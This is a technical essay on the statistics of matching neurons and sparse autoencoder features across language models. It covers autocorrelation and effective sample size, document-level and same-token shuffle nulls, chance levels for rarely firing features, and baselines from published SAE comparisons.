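The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would produce the same sampling noise as the dependent ones at hand. For two unrelated series of length $n$, with autocorrelations $r_x(k)$ and $r_y(k)$ at a distance of $k$ tokens, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} r_x(k)\,r_y(k)}$$

The correlation between the two series then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) trace such corrections to a 1935 paper by Bartlett in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*.

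Because the formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, persistence reduces the effective sample size only when both units have it. If the autocorrelations decay geometrically, as $a^k$ and $b^k$, the formula reduces to $n(1-ab)/(1+ab)$. Two features that each have an autocorrelation of 0.99 between neighbouring tokens provide about one independent observation per 100 tokens. But if one of them is a comma detector with no autocorrelation, every token counts as an independent observation. A slowly changing feature therefore has a higher chance level against slowly changing candidates than against quickly changing ones, even within a single search.

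Suppose a dataset has a million tokens, in 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and every feature is constant within a document. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes nearly this assumption about high-level features when it models how speakers produce language. Each document then contributes one value, repeated 1,000 times, so the correlation over a million tokens equals the correlation over 1,000 documents. For unrelated features, its standard deviation is 0.032, instead of the 0.001 it would be if tokens were independent. The best of 24,576 unrelated candidates therefore reaches about 0.13 by chance, instead of 0.004. Doubling the number of documents would lower this level to 0.09, but doubling their length would not change it.

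In this example, the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,500 instead of 1,000 if each feature's autocorrelation is averaged over the whole text. That average is $1-k/1000$, the share of token pairs at distance $k$ that lie in the same document. Multiplying the two features' averages treats their changes as unrelated in timing, but both features change at the same document boundaries. Afyouni and colleagues also give a version that avoids the averaging, $n^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x\Sigma_y)$, which gives exactly 1,000 here. The matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ hold the correlations between every pair of time points in each series.

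This matters more in smaller studies. Under the assumptions of the example, the 100 million tokens of the GPT-2 search would amount to 100,000 observations, and the best candidate would reach only about 0.014 by chance. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba used a hundredth as many tokens, so its chance level for such slow features would be about 0.15 rather than 0.005. That is half of 0.3, the bottom of the range where most of its semantically complex matches fell.

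### Nonsense correlations in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same problem, because firing rates drift slowly during a recording. *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) demonstrated it with public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. Using one-minute averages, Meijer correlated each neuron's firing rate with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, compared with 4.9% for a series of random numbers. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 34.7% remained significant.

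The size of the effect is consistent with a reduced effective sample size. If the spurious correlations were roughly normally distributed, a rate of 70% means that their standard deviation was about five times what the test assumed. The recordings would then contain at most 1/25 as many independent observations as minutes. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the prices, the share of significant neurons dropped sharply.

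Shuffling the prices minute by minute still left 41.5% of the neurons significant. Even the drop from 70% may not be real, because Meijer appears to have counted only correlations above the shuffled ones, which would miss most of the neurons with negative correlations.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten possible remedies on simulated data in which the activity of ten neurons drifted over 200 trials, independently of a behavioural variable such as running speed. The standard regression test was significant in all 1,000 simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a practical example. If an electrode moves and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, and the experimental condition happens to change at about the same time, the neuron seems to encode the condition.

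The most reliable remedy was the pseudosession method, in which the experimenter generates the behavioural variable at random and can therefore generate new versions of it for the null distribution. This doesn't carry over to matching units, because getting new activations from a trained network requires giving it new text. Session permutation, which pairs the neural activity of each session with the behaviour from another session, can be applied to matching units. It preserves the drifts within each recording, but needs at least five sessions recorded under the same conditions.

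With only one session, Harris recommends the linear shift. The researcher takes a segment from the middle of one series and compares it with segments of the other series, shifted by up to $N$ steps in either direction. Let $m$ be the number of shifts, including zero, at which the association is at least as strong as without a shift. The test rejects independence at level $\alpha$ if

$$m \le \alpha\,(N+1)$$

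Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proved that this keeps the false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ if the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. There are $2N+1$ shifts in total, but using $2N+1$ in place of $N+1$ can double the error rate because neighbouring shifts are nearly identical. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently developed the same test. In Meijer's data, 5.6% of neurons were significant under session permutation and 4.2% under the linear shift, close to the intended 5%.

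Circular shifts did much worse in Harris's simulations. They move a series along in time and attach the end to the beginning, which creates a sudden jump if the two ends differ. Real drifting signals have no such jumps, so the shifted series predict behaviour less well than a real unrelated series would, and the null distribution is too low.

Testing on held-out data did not solve the problem either. When Harris held out random time points, predictions from unrelated neurons beat a baseline that used no neurons in 100% of simulations. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials reduced this to 54% for one kind of behavioural variable and 92% for another. Similarly, splitting text tokens randomly into two halves puts tokens from the same documents in both, so the halves are not independent.

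Brain scans are a closer parallel to matching units. Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person, so any correlation could only be due to chance. A test that ignored autocorrelation found 40 significant regions. Their correction, which estimates autocorrelation separately for each region, reduced this to three. One region with almost no autocorrelation had nearly the same score after the correction, as the product in the formula predicts.

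### Five ways to shuffle text

The table shows the results of applying five shuffles to the worked example. The circular shift result is an average over random shifts by at least one document.

| What the researcher moves | Keeps runs of activity | Keeps position | Keeps the current token | Best of 24,576 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | No | No | No | 0.004 |
| The whole series, in a circle | Yes | No | No | 0.10 |
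| Blocks of 100 tokens | Within blocks | No | No | 0.04 |
| Whole documents | Yes | Yes | No | 0.13 |
| Activations on the same token | No | No | Yes | 0.004 |

Shuffling single tokens is the ordinary permutation null, with tokens as the inputs. It removes all traces of order. When *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffled the words of texts, the autocorrelation was indistinguishable from zero at every distance. The null hypothesis is that the units are unrelated and that tokens are independent. Tokens in text are not independent, so a score may exceed this null for that reason alone, even if the units are unrelated. The method is still useful for ruling out matches, because a score that does not exceed even this low level is no evidence of a shared unit.

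A circular shift tests whether two units agree more on the same token than on tokens a fixed distance apart. It creates a jump where the end of the text is joined to the start. This is less serious for text than for brain recordings, because a collection of 1,000 unrelated documents already contains 999 such jumps, though it would matter for a single long book.

Short shifts cause a different error. After a shift of 100 tokens in the worked example, 90% of tokens are still paired with a token from their own document, so the shuffled scores are too high. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026), a study of directional structure in time series, requires shifts of at least 30 steps. For text, shifts should be at least as long as the longest document.

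Longer shifts usually misalign the two networks' document boundaries. Each document in network A is then paired with parts of two documents in network B, whose values partly average out, so the chance level in the table is 0.10 instead of 0.13. Shifting also moves the beginning of one document to the middle of another, so two units that respond only to first tokens seem to match far better than chance. The linear shift has this problem too. It also requires stationary activations, but Lubana and colleagues found that activations change with position, so they don't fully meet this requirement.

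Cutting the series into blocks and shuffling them preserves dependence over distances shorter than a block. The null hypothesis is that the units are unrelated and that no dependence carries over from one block to the next. In the example, blocks of 100 tokens give 10,000 blocks to shuffle, but the text contains only 1,000 independent documents. The resulting chance level is therefore about a third of what it should be.

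Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence between tokens, but that dependence may not end at any length. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that persistence is scale-free, with no characteristic length, across the collections of text it examined. Yuan and Shou add that the junctions between blocks disrupt the series and make such tests inexact. Block shuffling is therefore mainly an option for a single long text with no documents to swap.

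Shuffling whole documents is session permutation applied to text. The researcher pairs network A's activations on each document with network B's activations on a different document, matching tokens by position. This preserves runs of activity within each document and all effects of position. The null hypothesis is that, apart from the effects of position, the two networks' activations on the same document are unrelated.

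The shuffled correlations do not average zero here. Any shuffle that moves activations only within groups has a null distribution centred on

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}\sum_g w_g\,(\bar x_g-\bar x)(\bar y_g-\bar y)$$

where $w_g$ is the share of tokens in group $g$, $\bar x_g$ and $\bar y_g$ are the two units' average activations in that group, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations. For a whole-document swap, the groups are positions. Two neurons that fire only on the first token keep a correlation of 1 after every swap, so their perfect match does not count as evidence.

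The method needs documents of equal length, so a researcher can either cut them to size or swap only documents of similar length. The documents must also be independent. Duplicates and chapters of the same book are not, so it is safer to move them together. Harris similarly warns that when sessions come from different animals, differences between the animals can create a correlation. If half of the documents are computer code, every feature in A that prefers code will correlate with every such feature in B. This relation is real but crude, and swapping code only with code keeps it from counting as similarity above chance.

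**Activations on the same token.** None of the other shuffles controls for matches that depend only on the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the features in an SAE for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, such as "bank", a same-token shuffle takes all its occurrences and randomly re-pairs network A's activations with network B's. The null hypothesis is that the units have nothing in common beyond their average response to each token.

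The formula for $\bar\rho$ applies again, with tokens as the groups, and the result can be high. Suppose two features fire on every "bank" and nowhere else, "bank" is rare, and each feature's activation on it varies with a standard deviation of half its mean. If their responses to context are unrelated, their correlation is still 0.8. If context affects them in exactly opposite ways, with one responding more strongly to river banks and the other less, the correlation is 0.6, which still passes a threshold of 0.5. Comparing 0.6 with a same-token null centred on 0.8 would show that the features respond to context in opposite ways.

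This shuffle breaks up documents, so it is too lenient for features that respond to a topic. A token that occurs only once cannot move. The shuffle also doesn't account for matches that depend on the previous token, and Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that almost 70% of features reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same pair would address this, but many pairs are too rare to shuffle.

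A researcher could control for both tokens and documents by subtracting each unit's average activation on the current token and then swapping whole documents. This is only approximate, because, as Harris points out, session permutation is no longer guaranteed to be valid when controlling for a third variable related to both series, as the tokens are here. Harris suggests an approximate test that removes the third variable's effect using both sessions being compared, then checks whether the association is stronger within sessions than between them.

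### Language-model studies with related controls

Studies that match units between language models do not appear to have used a document-level or same-token null. The closest equivalents come from studies that examine one model or compare SAEs for one model, and they serve other purposes.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a document-level null with its measure of persistence. It calculates how often a feature fires in both of two adjacent passages from the same document, then subtracts how often the feature fires in both of two passages of the same lengths from different documents. The subtraction removes the agreement that arises only because the feature fires often. Applying the same comparison to a feature in one network and a feature in another would be a simple version of the whole-document swap.

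*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also uses a restricted shuffle for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It shuffles head labels only within each layer, because heads in a layer share their inputs and are not independent. This accounts for dependence between heads but does not address dependence between tokens.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired features from two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by the token they detect, then compared the number of layers in which each feature mattered causally. The two families agreed for 93% of code and mathematics tokens but only 29% of function words, such as "the". An overall match rate could similarly depend on which kinds of token a dictionary covers, so rates are worth reporting by type of token even without a same-token null.

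Another option is to shuffle the words before the model reads them. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) did this and found that the neurons and SAE features it selected were largely the same as with the original texts. If two units from different models match as well on scrambled text as on the original, their match probably depends on individual words. But scrambled text is unlike anything in the models' training data, and the researcher has to run both models on it, whereas swapping documents or same-token activations only reorders recorded activations.

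## How many tokens does a rare feature need?

Some dictionary features fire on only about one token in 100,000. Such a feature fires about ten times in a million tokens, so its correlation with another rare feature depends almost entirely on whether the two features' few firings coincide.

### Counting coincidences

The calculation is simplest if a feature is either on or off. Suppose a feature in network A fires on $k_1$ of $N$ tokens, a candidate in network B fires on $k_2$, and both fire on $m$ of them. For two on/off variables, the Pearson correlation equals a quantity called the phi coefficient, as *smartcor* (2026) proves in a paper on choosing correlation measures. In these counts it is

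$$r = \frac{Nm - k_1k_2}{\sqrt{k_1(N-k_1)\,k_2(N-k_2)}}$$

If both features fire $k$ times, this simplifies to

$$r = \frac{m - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N} \approx \frac{m}{k} \quad \text{when } k \ll N$$

Two features that each fire ten times and coincide four times therefore have a correlation of about 0.4.

If the features are unrelated, each of A's $k$ firings has a probability of $k/N$ of landing on one of B's, so we expect $k^2/N$ coincidences. This is tiny for a single rare pair, but the search covers $p$ candidates. As long as $k^2/N$ is small, the expected number of candidates that share at least $m$ firings with the feature is about

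$$p\,\binom{k}{m}^{2}\frac{m!}{N^m}$$

For $m = 1$ this is simply $pk^2/N$.

Two published searches provide realistic sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia models using 30,000 tokens and dictionaries of 32,768 features. If every feature fires on three tokens, the expected number of tokens on which a given pair fires together by chance is 0.0003. About 10 of the 32,768 candidates will therefore share one firing with any given feature by chance, which makes its best match about 0.33. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba used a million tokens and 589,824 candidates. If every feature fires on ten tokens, about 59 candidates share one firing with a given feature by chance, and its best match is about 0.1.

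The table gives the typical best match between unrelated features for other numbers of firings.

| Firings of each feature | 30,000 tokens, 32,768 candidates | 1 million tokens, 589,824 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for 66% of features, otherwise about 0 | 1 for 45% of features, otherwise about 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

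For normally distributed activations, the chance level would be about 0.024 in the smaller search and 0.005 in the larger one. Chance levels for features that fire 1,000 times are close to these values, while those for features that fire three times are far higher. More text lowers the chance level because it contains more firings. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires three times in 30,000 tokens and 100 times in a million, so its chance level falls from 0.33 to 0.02 even though the larger search has 18 times as many candidates.

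By this calculation, a match above 0.5 can be convincing even if the feature fires only a few times. A feature that fires three times would have to share two firings with a candidate, and chance would produce such a match for only about one feature in 1,500 in the smaller search and one in 100,000 in the larger one. But the calculation assumes that all features are equally rare, that every firing is equally strong and that firings are independent, and none of these assumptions holds for real features.

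### When one feature is broader than the other

If two units fire $k_1$ and $k_2$ times and coincide once, their correlation is about $1/\sqrt{k_1k_2}$. A feature that fires ten times and coincides once with a candidate that fires once scores 0.32, compared with 0.1 if the candidate also fires ten times. If a tenth of the 589,824 candidates fired just once, about 45% of features that fire ten times would find such a match by chance. Any minimum number of firings should therefore apply to the candidates as well as to the features being matched.

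Unequal firing rates also limit how well a real match can score. The number of coincidences can't exceed the number of firings of the rarer feature. Setting $m = k_1$, where $k_1 < k_2$, gives the highest possible correlation:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k_1(N-k_2)}{k_2(N-k_1)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k_1}{k_2}}$$

*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the same bound and notes that it reaches 1 only if the two rates are equal. A broad feature can fire every time the narrow one does, but it also fires on many tokens where the narrow one doesn't, and each of these lowers the correlation. If the narrow feature fires a quarter as often as the broad one, the correlation can be at most 0.5. For a correlation of 0.7, the narrow feature must fire at least 49% as often, and for 0.95, about 90%.

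Dictionaries of different sizes often contain such pairs. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. In a dictionary of 4,096, it had split into three features, one firing mainly on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. If the three divided the original feature's firings equally, none could correlate with it above 0.58. Bricken and colleagues suggest that differences in how features split may explain some of the low correlations between their two models.

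Whether the ceiling is a defect depends on the claim. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that the phi coefficient measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly they depend on each other. In their example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. Phi is only 0.23, but its ceiling for these numbers is 0.28. Dividing phi by its ceiling gives Cole's coefficient, which is 0.83 here. A low score for a broad and a narrow feature is correct if the claim is that two networks have the same unit, but misleading if the claim is that both networks represent base64.

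Dividing by the ceiling is risky in a search over thousands of candidates, because very broad candidates can score highly by luck. A candidate active on 30% of tokens has a 2.7% chance of covering all three firings of an unrelated feature, which would give it a perfect Cole's coefficient. With 40 such candidates, about two thirds of features that fire three times would have a perfect match by chance. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016), a study of which diseases occur together, found a similar problem. Phi was biased towards pairs of diseases that were about equally common, and replacing its denominator with the rate of the rarer disease produced a larger bias towards unequal pairs.

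Bricken and colleagues used a related score, the masked cosine, to trace how features split. It compares two features' activations only on the tokens where one of them fires, repeats this for the other feature, and keeps the higher value. For on/off features that each fire $k$ times and coincide $m$ times, it equals $\sqrt{m/k}$. With this score, the chance levels in the two searches would rise from 0.33 and 0.1 to 0.58 and 0.32. They left the rarest features out of this analysis, which removes the worst cases, and used the score to draw links between features rather than to count matches.

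### When one firing is much stronger than the rest

Real activations vary in size, and the Pearson correlation gives the largest ones the most weight. For rare features the averages are close to zero, so the correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \,\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

Suppose each feature fires ten times, with nine activations of 1 and one of 3. The sum of squares is 18, and the largest activation contributes half of it. If two unrelated features have their largest activations on the same token and never fire together on any other, their correlation is 9/18, or 0.5. In the search over a million tokens, about 45% of features would have at least one such candidate. If the largest activation were 10 instead of 3, the correlation would be 0.92 and would depend almost entirely on one of the feature's ten firings.

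The theory of the largest correlation is little help here. Jiang's limit required the activations, raised to a power above 30, to have a finite average. Heiny, Mikosch and Yslas (2020), in *Point process convergence for the off-diagonal entries of sample covariance matrices*, summarize how far later work has relaxed this requirement. If the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of observations, a finite average of the sixth power is enough, but a finite average of a lower power is not. If it grows as the square of the number of observations, their condition requires a finite average of the tenth power.

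An on/off feature meets any such condition because its values are bounded, but this helps little in practice. After rescaling to a variance of 1, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has an average sixth power of about $10^{10}$, compared with 15 for a normal distribution. The limit describes what happens as the sample grows while the firing rate stays the same, and ten firings are far too few for it to apply.

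Heiny and colleagues also cite a result that explains why one token can dominate a correlation. Suppose the probability that a single term in a sum exceeds $x$ falls like $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 2. Moderately large sums of $n$ such terms come from many terms that deviate in the same direction, but beyond roughly $\sqrt{(\alpha-2)\ln n}$ standard deviations, a large sum comes from one huge term. In a correlation, each term is the product of two activations on one token. For a million tokens and $\alpha = 3$, the change happens at about 3.7 standard deviations. With normal tails, the best of 589,824 candidates would lie about 4.8 standard deviations out, which is well within the range where a single token determines the result.

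*Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) points out that even simple forms of dependence between variables can also replace the Gumbel distribution with a different limit for the maximum. Dictionary features are heavy-tailed and resemble one another, so no ready-made formula covers them, and shuffling the inputs is safer.

Variation in activation size can also lower the score of a real match. Wang and colleagues observed that two features may respond to the same high-level theme but fire most strongly on different examples of it. Rare features that share a theme may therefore correlate only moderately, and a high correlation may come from a single shared token. Recomputing the correlation without the token that contributes most to it helps to tell these cases apart.

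### When the firings come from one document

Rare features often fire several times in quick succession. Suppose that each feature fires on ten consecutive tokens somewhere in a million tokens, as a feature for a particular web address might. When two such runs overlap, they often share several tokens. With 589,824 unrelated candidates that fire in the same way, about 45% of features would have a perfect match by chance, and 83% would have a match of 0.9 or more. If the ten firings were scattered instead, the best match would be only 0.1.

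A feature that is active throughout a single document is an even clearer case. If the million tokens are split evenly into 1,000 documents, the feature fires on 1,000 tokens. But if every candidate is also active throughout one document, about 590 of them will match it perfectly by chance.

The same formulas apply if we count documents instead of tokens. With 1,000 documents, a feature active throughout three of them typically has a best match of 0.67 by chance. For features active throughout ten, the typical best match is 0.3 or 0.4, and fewer than one in 200 reaches 0.5. Using the effective sample size makes a similar correction for a whole series, but for a rare feature it is simpler to count the documents in which it fires.

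Even separate documents may not be enough if many rare features respond to the same odd input. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported training a sparse autoencoder in which more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. On one input, 95% of these ultra-rare features fired. Their encoder vectors were almost all the same, and the same direction appeared when Nanda trained with other random seeds. Matching features between two such autoencoders could produce thousands of matches that all reflect this one direction.

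### Exact tests and rank scores

An exact test takes the number of firings into account directly. If A's feature fires $k_1$ times and B's fires $k_2$ times, the probability of at least $m$ coincidences between unrelated features is given by the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{j \ge m} \frac{\binom{k_1}{j}\binom{N-k_1}{k_2-j}}{\binom{N}{k_2}}$$

In the search over 30,000 tokens, two features that fire three times each and coincide once have a correlation of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.0003. Multiplying that p-value by the 32,768 candidates gives 9.8 expected matches by luck, so the correlation is meaningless. If the features coincide twice, the correlation is 0.67 and the p-value is $2\times10^{-8}$. That gives only 0.0007 expected matches by luck, so the correlation is probably meaningful.

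The test works for any pair of firing rates, but it assumes that firings are independent, so researchers should apply it to documents rather than tokens when firings are bunched. Frequent features can also get low p-values even when they match weakly. If two features each fire 10,000 times in a million tokens, we expect 100 coincidences by chance. A count of 150 is five standard deviations higher, but the correlation is only 0.005. P-values are therefore useful for discarding lucky matches, but researchers need a separate score to measure how strong a match is.

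Rank correlations reduce the influence of a single large activation. Spearman's correlation replaces each activation with its rank among all tokens. When a feature is zero on nearly every token, its nonzero activations all have almost the same rank, so the result is close to the on/off correlation. In the example with one activation of 10 and nine of 1, the correlation of the chance match falls from 0.92 to about 0.1. The drawback is that a weak activation counts as much as a strong one, so agreement in strength no longer raises the correlation of a real match.

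Rank correlations don't solve the problem of too few firings. Pohle and colleagues note that for on/off data, Spearman's correlation and the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties both equal phi, so a one-in-three coincidence still scores 0.33. Without the correction for ties, Kendall's tau is unusable here. A bound in *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) implies that two identical on/off features that fire on 0.1% of tokens can score at most about 0.002, because nearly all pairs of tokens are tied at zero.

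Another option is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which either fires. If each feature fires on three tokens and they share one, the overlap is 0.2. But a difference in how often the features fire lowers the maximum overlap more than the maximum correlation. If the narrow feature fires a quarter as often as the broad one, the overlap can be at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 for correlation.

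### Collecting text where the feature fires

The number of tokens needed to study a feature grows in proportion to the feature's rarity. To see 100 firings on average, a researcher needs 100,000 tokens for a feature that fires on one token in 1,000, and 10 million for one that fires on one in 100,000. Bricken and colleagues show a dictionary whose rarest group of features fires on about one token in 10 million, and those features would need about a billion tokens.

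To save computation, one can search a large collection with one model and run the second model only on passages where the first model's feature fires. But these passages are not a representative sample. Suppose A's feature fires on one token in 100,000, and a candidate in B fires on all of those tokens and on nine times as many others. Their true correlation is 0.32. In a sample of 100 tokens where A's feature fires and 100 random tokens, the candidate fires on all of the first group and almost none of the second, so the correlation is close to 1.

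Sampling in both directions corrects this. Let $u$ be the share of A's firings on which B's feature also fires, and $v$ the share of B's firings on which A's feature also fires. For rare on/off features,

$$r \approx \sqrt{uv}$$

because $u = m/k_1$ and $v = m/k_2$. In the example, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.1, which gives the correct value of 0.32. The two shares also reveal which feature is broader. Collecting a separate sample for every candidate would take too much computation, so this method suits a short list of promising matches. Passages chosen for their strongest activations would still be unrepresentative, and the samples should include weak firings too.

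### Which features does a firing minimum remove?

The usual remedy is to leave out features that fire fewer than a minimum number of times. This avoids most lucky matches, but it also changes which features the match rate describes. We can estimate the effect from *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), which pairs the features of independently trained SAEs for Pythia-160M and reports their average decoder cosine by firing rate. The last column converts the rates into expected firings in a sample of 30,000 tokens.

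| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average decoder cosine | Expected firings in 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | Under 0.1 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.1–1.6 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 1.6–36 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 36–800 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 800–17,800 |

In a sample of 30,000 tokens, about 78% of these features would fire fewer than 36 times on average, and 16% would fire less than twice. Requiring at least 100 firings would therefore remove most of the dictionary. In a sample of a million tokens, the same requirement would remove the first two groups and a small part of the third.

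Rare features are also less reproducible for reasons other than sampling noise. Decoder cosines don't depend on the evaluation text, so too few firings in that text can't explain the low values in the first rows. *Position* found that, in artificial data where some concepts were much more common than others, SAEs gave common concepts a disproportionate share of the dictionary. The share grew roughly as the 1.4th power of a concept's frequency, so a concept half as common as another received about 38% as many features. The rare concepts had too few features, so different training runs represented them differently.

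Leaving out rare features therefore raises the match rate partly by removing features that really are less shared. In the table, dropping the first two groups removes 16% of the features and raises the average cosine from 0.83 to 0.85. This change is small, but it could be larger for a match rate with a strict threshold or for a dictionary with more rare features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found a similar pattern in 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it (a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more), and unstable if at most 5% did. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. The lower rate is still 1,800 firings per million tokens, although a few frequent features may account for much of that average. Many unstable features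 would probably pass a minimum of 100 firings in a million tokens.

Rare, unstable features may also matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are less active. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable features. A match rate weighted by activity would therefore be higher than one that counts every feature equally. Both rates are legitimate, but only the unweighted one describes the whole dictionary.

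### Firing rate and crowded neighbours

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested how well firing rate predicts a feature's stability. They trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on one layer of Pythia-70m, each with 8,192 features. They excluded from the analysis features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million held-out tokens, or about one token in 13,000, partly to keep the prediction from succeeding merely by recognizing dead features.

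The share of features that met the minimum fell from 97.3% when the SAE kept 64 features active per token to 89.4% with 128 and 21.4% with 256. With 256, 3.4% of all features were stable, compared with about 16% of those that met the minimum, so the choice of denominator changed the result almost fivefold. Most of the excluded features were dead rather than rare, since about 69% of the dictionary never fired. A study should report dead and rare features separately, because rare features need more text, while dead ones have no activations to match.

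Among the features that passed the minimum, firing rate was a weak predictor of stability. Lim and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the SAEs with 64 active features, firing rate scored 0.610. Neighbour crowding, the average decoder cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, scored 0.816, and adding firing rate raised this only to 0.818. Six statistics together scored 0.869, and leaving out firing rate made no difference. The minimum removed fewer than 3% of the features, so it can't have hidden much of the effect of rarity.

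Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to have the opposite effect, because they thought every training run would be forced to find an isolated direction but would have more freedom in a crowded region. A feature in a crowded region has more candidates nearby, so it could pass the 0.7 threshold without matching its true counterpart. To test this, they randomly rotated the partner dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but removes any correspondence. No feature then had a match above 0.7. When they instead labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before, crowding predicted the labels at chance level (0.501).

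The rotation also removes any tendency of the two dictionaries' features to cluster in the same directions, so this test alone doesn't exclude chance matches within a shared region. Activations provide better evidence. Stable features and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90 on the evaluation tokens, while second-best matches, nearest neighbours in the same dictionary and random features with similar firing rates had medians of 0.03 or less. Lim and colleagues chose the matches by decoder cosine, so the search did not select for high activation correlations. Agreement was also higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87), the opposite of what chance matches in crowded regions would produce.

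All the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes their dictionaries easier to match. At least with that shared order, a feature that fires 100 or more times shouldn't be dismissed just because it is rarer than others. In GPT-2 small, firing rate predicted stability no better than guessing (0.49), while crowding was again the best single predictor, at about 0.70.

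## Which baselines suit dictionary features?

SAE training choices change best-match scores even when the models being compared stay the same. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their training seed. With 512 features per dictionary, 91.8% had a match in the other SAE. The share fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also kept 64 features active per token instead of 32.

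Paulo and Belrose varied these settings separately. The share of matching features fell when they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active features, and rose when they trained longer. SAEs that penalize total activation also agreed more than SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, even at the same sparsity. The same two models may therefore appear to share few features when studied with large dictionaries and most features when studied with small ones. To interpret a score, we need both the chance level (a floor) and the agreement between two SAEs for the same model (a ceiling).

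The chance level for dictionary features has to account for their sparsity. A random rotation of a layer produces dense mixtures of its units, which can't correlate highly with a rarely active feature as sparse candidates can, so this baseline may set the chance level too low.

### A floor and two ceilings

Wang and colleagues included one lower and two upper baselines in their comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and both models are 768 dimensions wide. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer's output and recorded every feature's activations on a million tokens. For each of Pythia's 294,912 features, they took the highest correlation with any of Mamba's 589,824 features. These highest correlations averaged 0.681. More than 55% were above 0.7, and more than 25% were above 0.95.

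As a lower baseline, the researchers replaced Mamba's SAEs with random ones of the same size, keeping only the most active features on each token to match the original sparsity. They repeated the search for best matches 16 times and fitted a normal distribution to the 16 average similarities. According to this fit, a random SAE has less than a 1% probability of an average above 0.196.

The floor of 0.196 is about forty times the level of pure noise in this search, about 0.005. Random features still respond to Mamba's activations on the same text, so they pick up topics, common words and dominant directions. This floor applies only to the average score, so a researcher would need the distribution of individual scores under the random SAE to decide whether one feature's match of 0.3 is above chance.

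A random SAE can have the right number of active features per token but the wrong firing rates for individual features. If Mamba's activations have a large constant component, random features that point along it would be among the most active on nearly every token, and most of the others would never fire. The search would have far fewer usable candidates than in a trained dictionary, so the estimated chance level would be too low. Comparing the firing rates of random and trained features would reveal this problem, and subtracting the average activation before applying the random SAE would reduce it.

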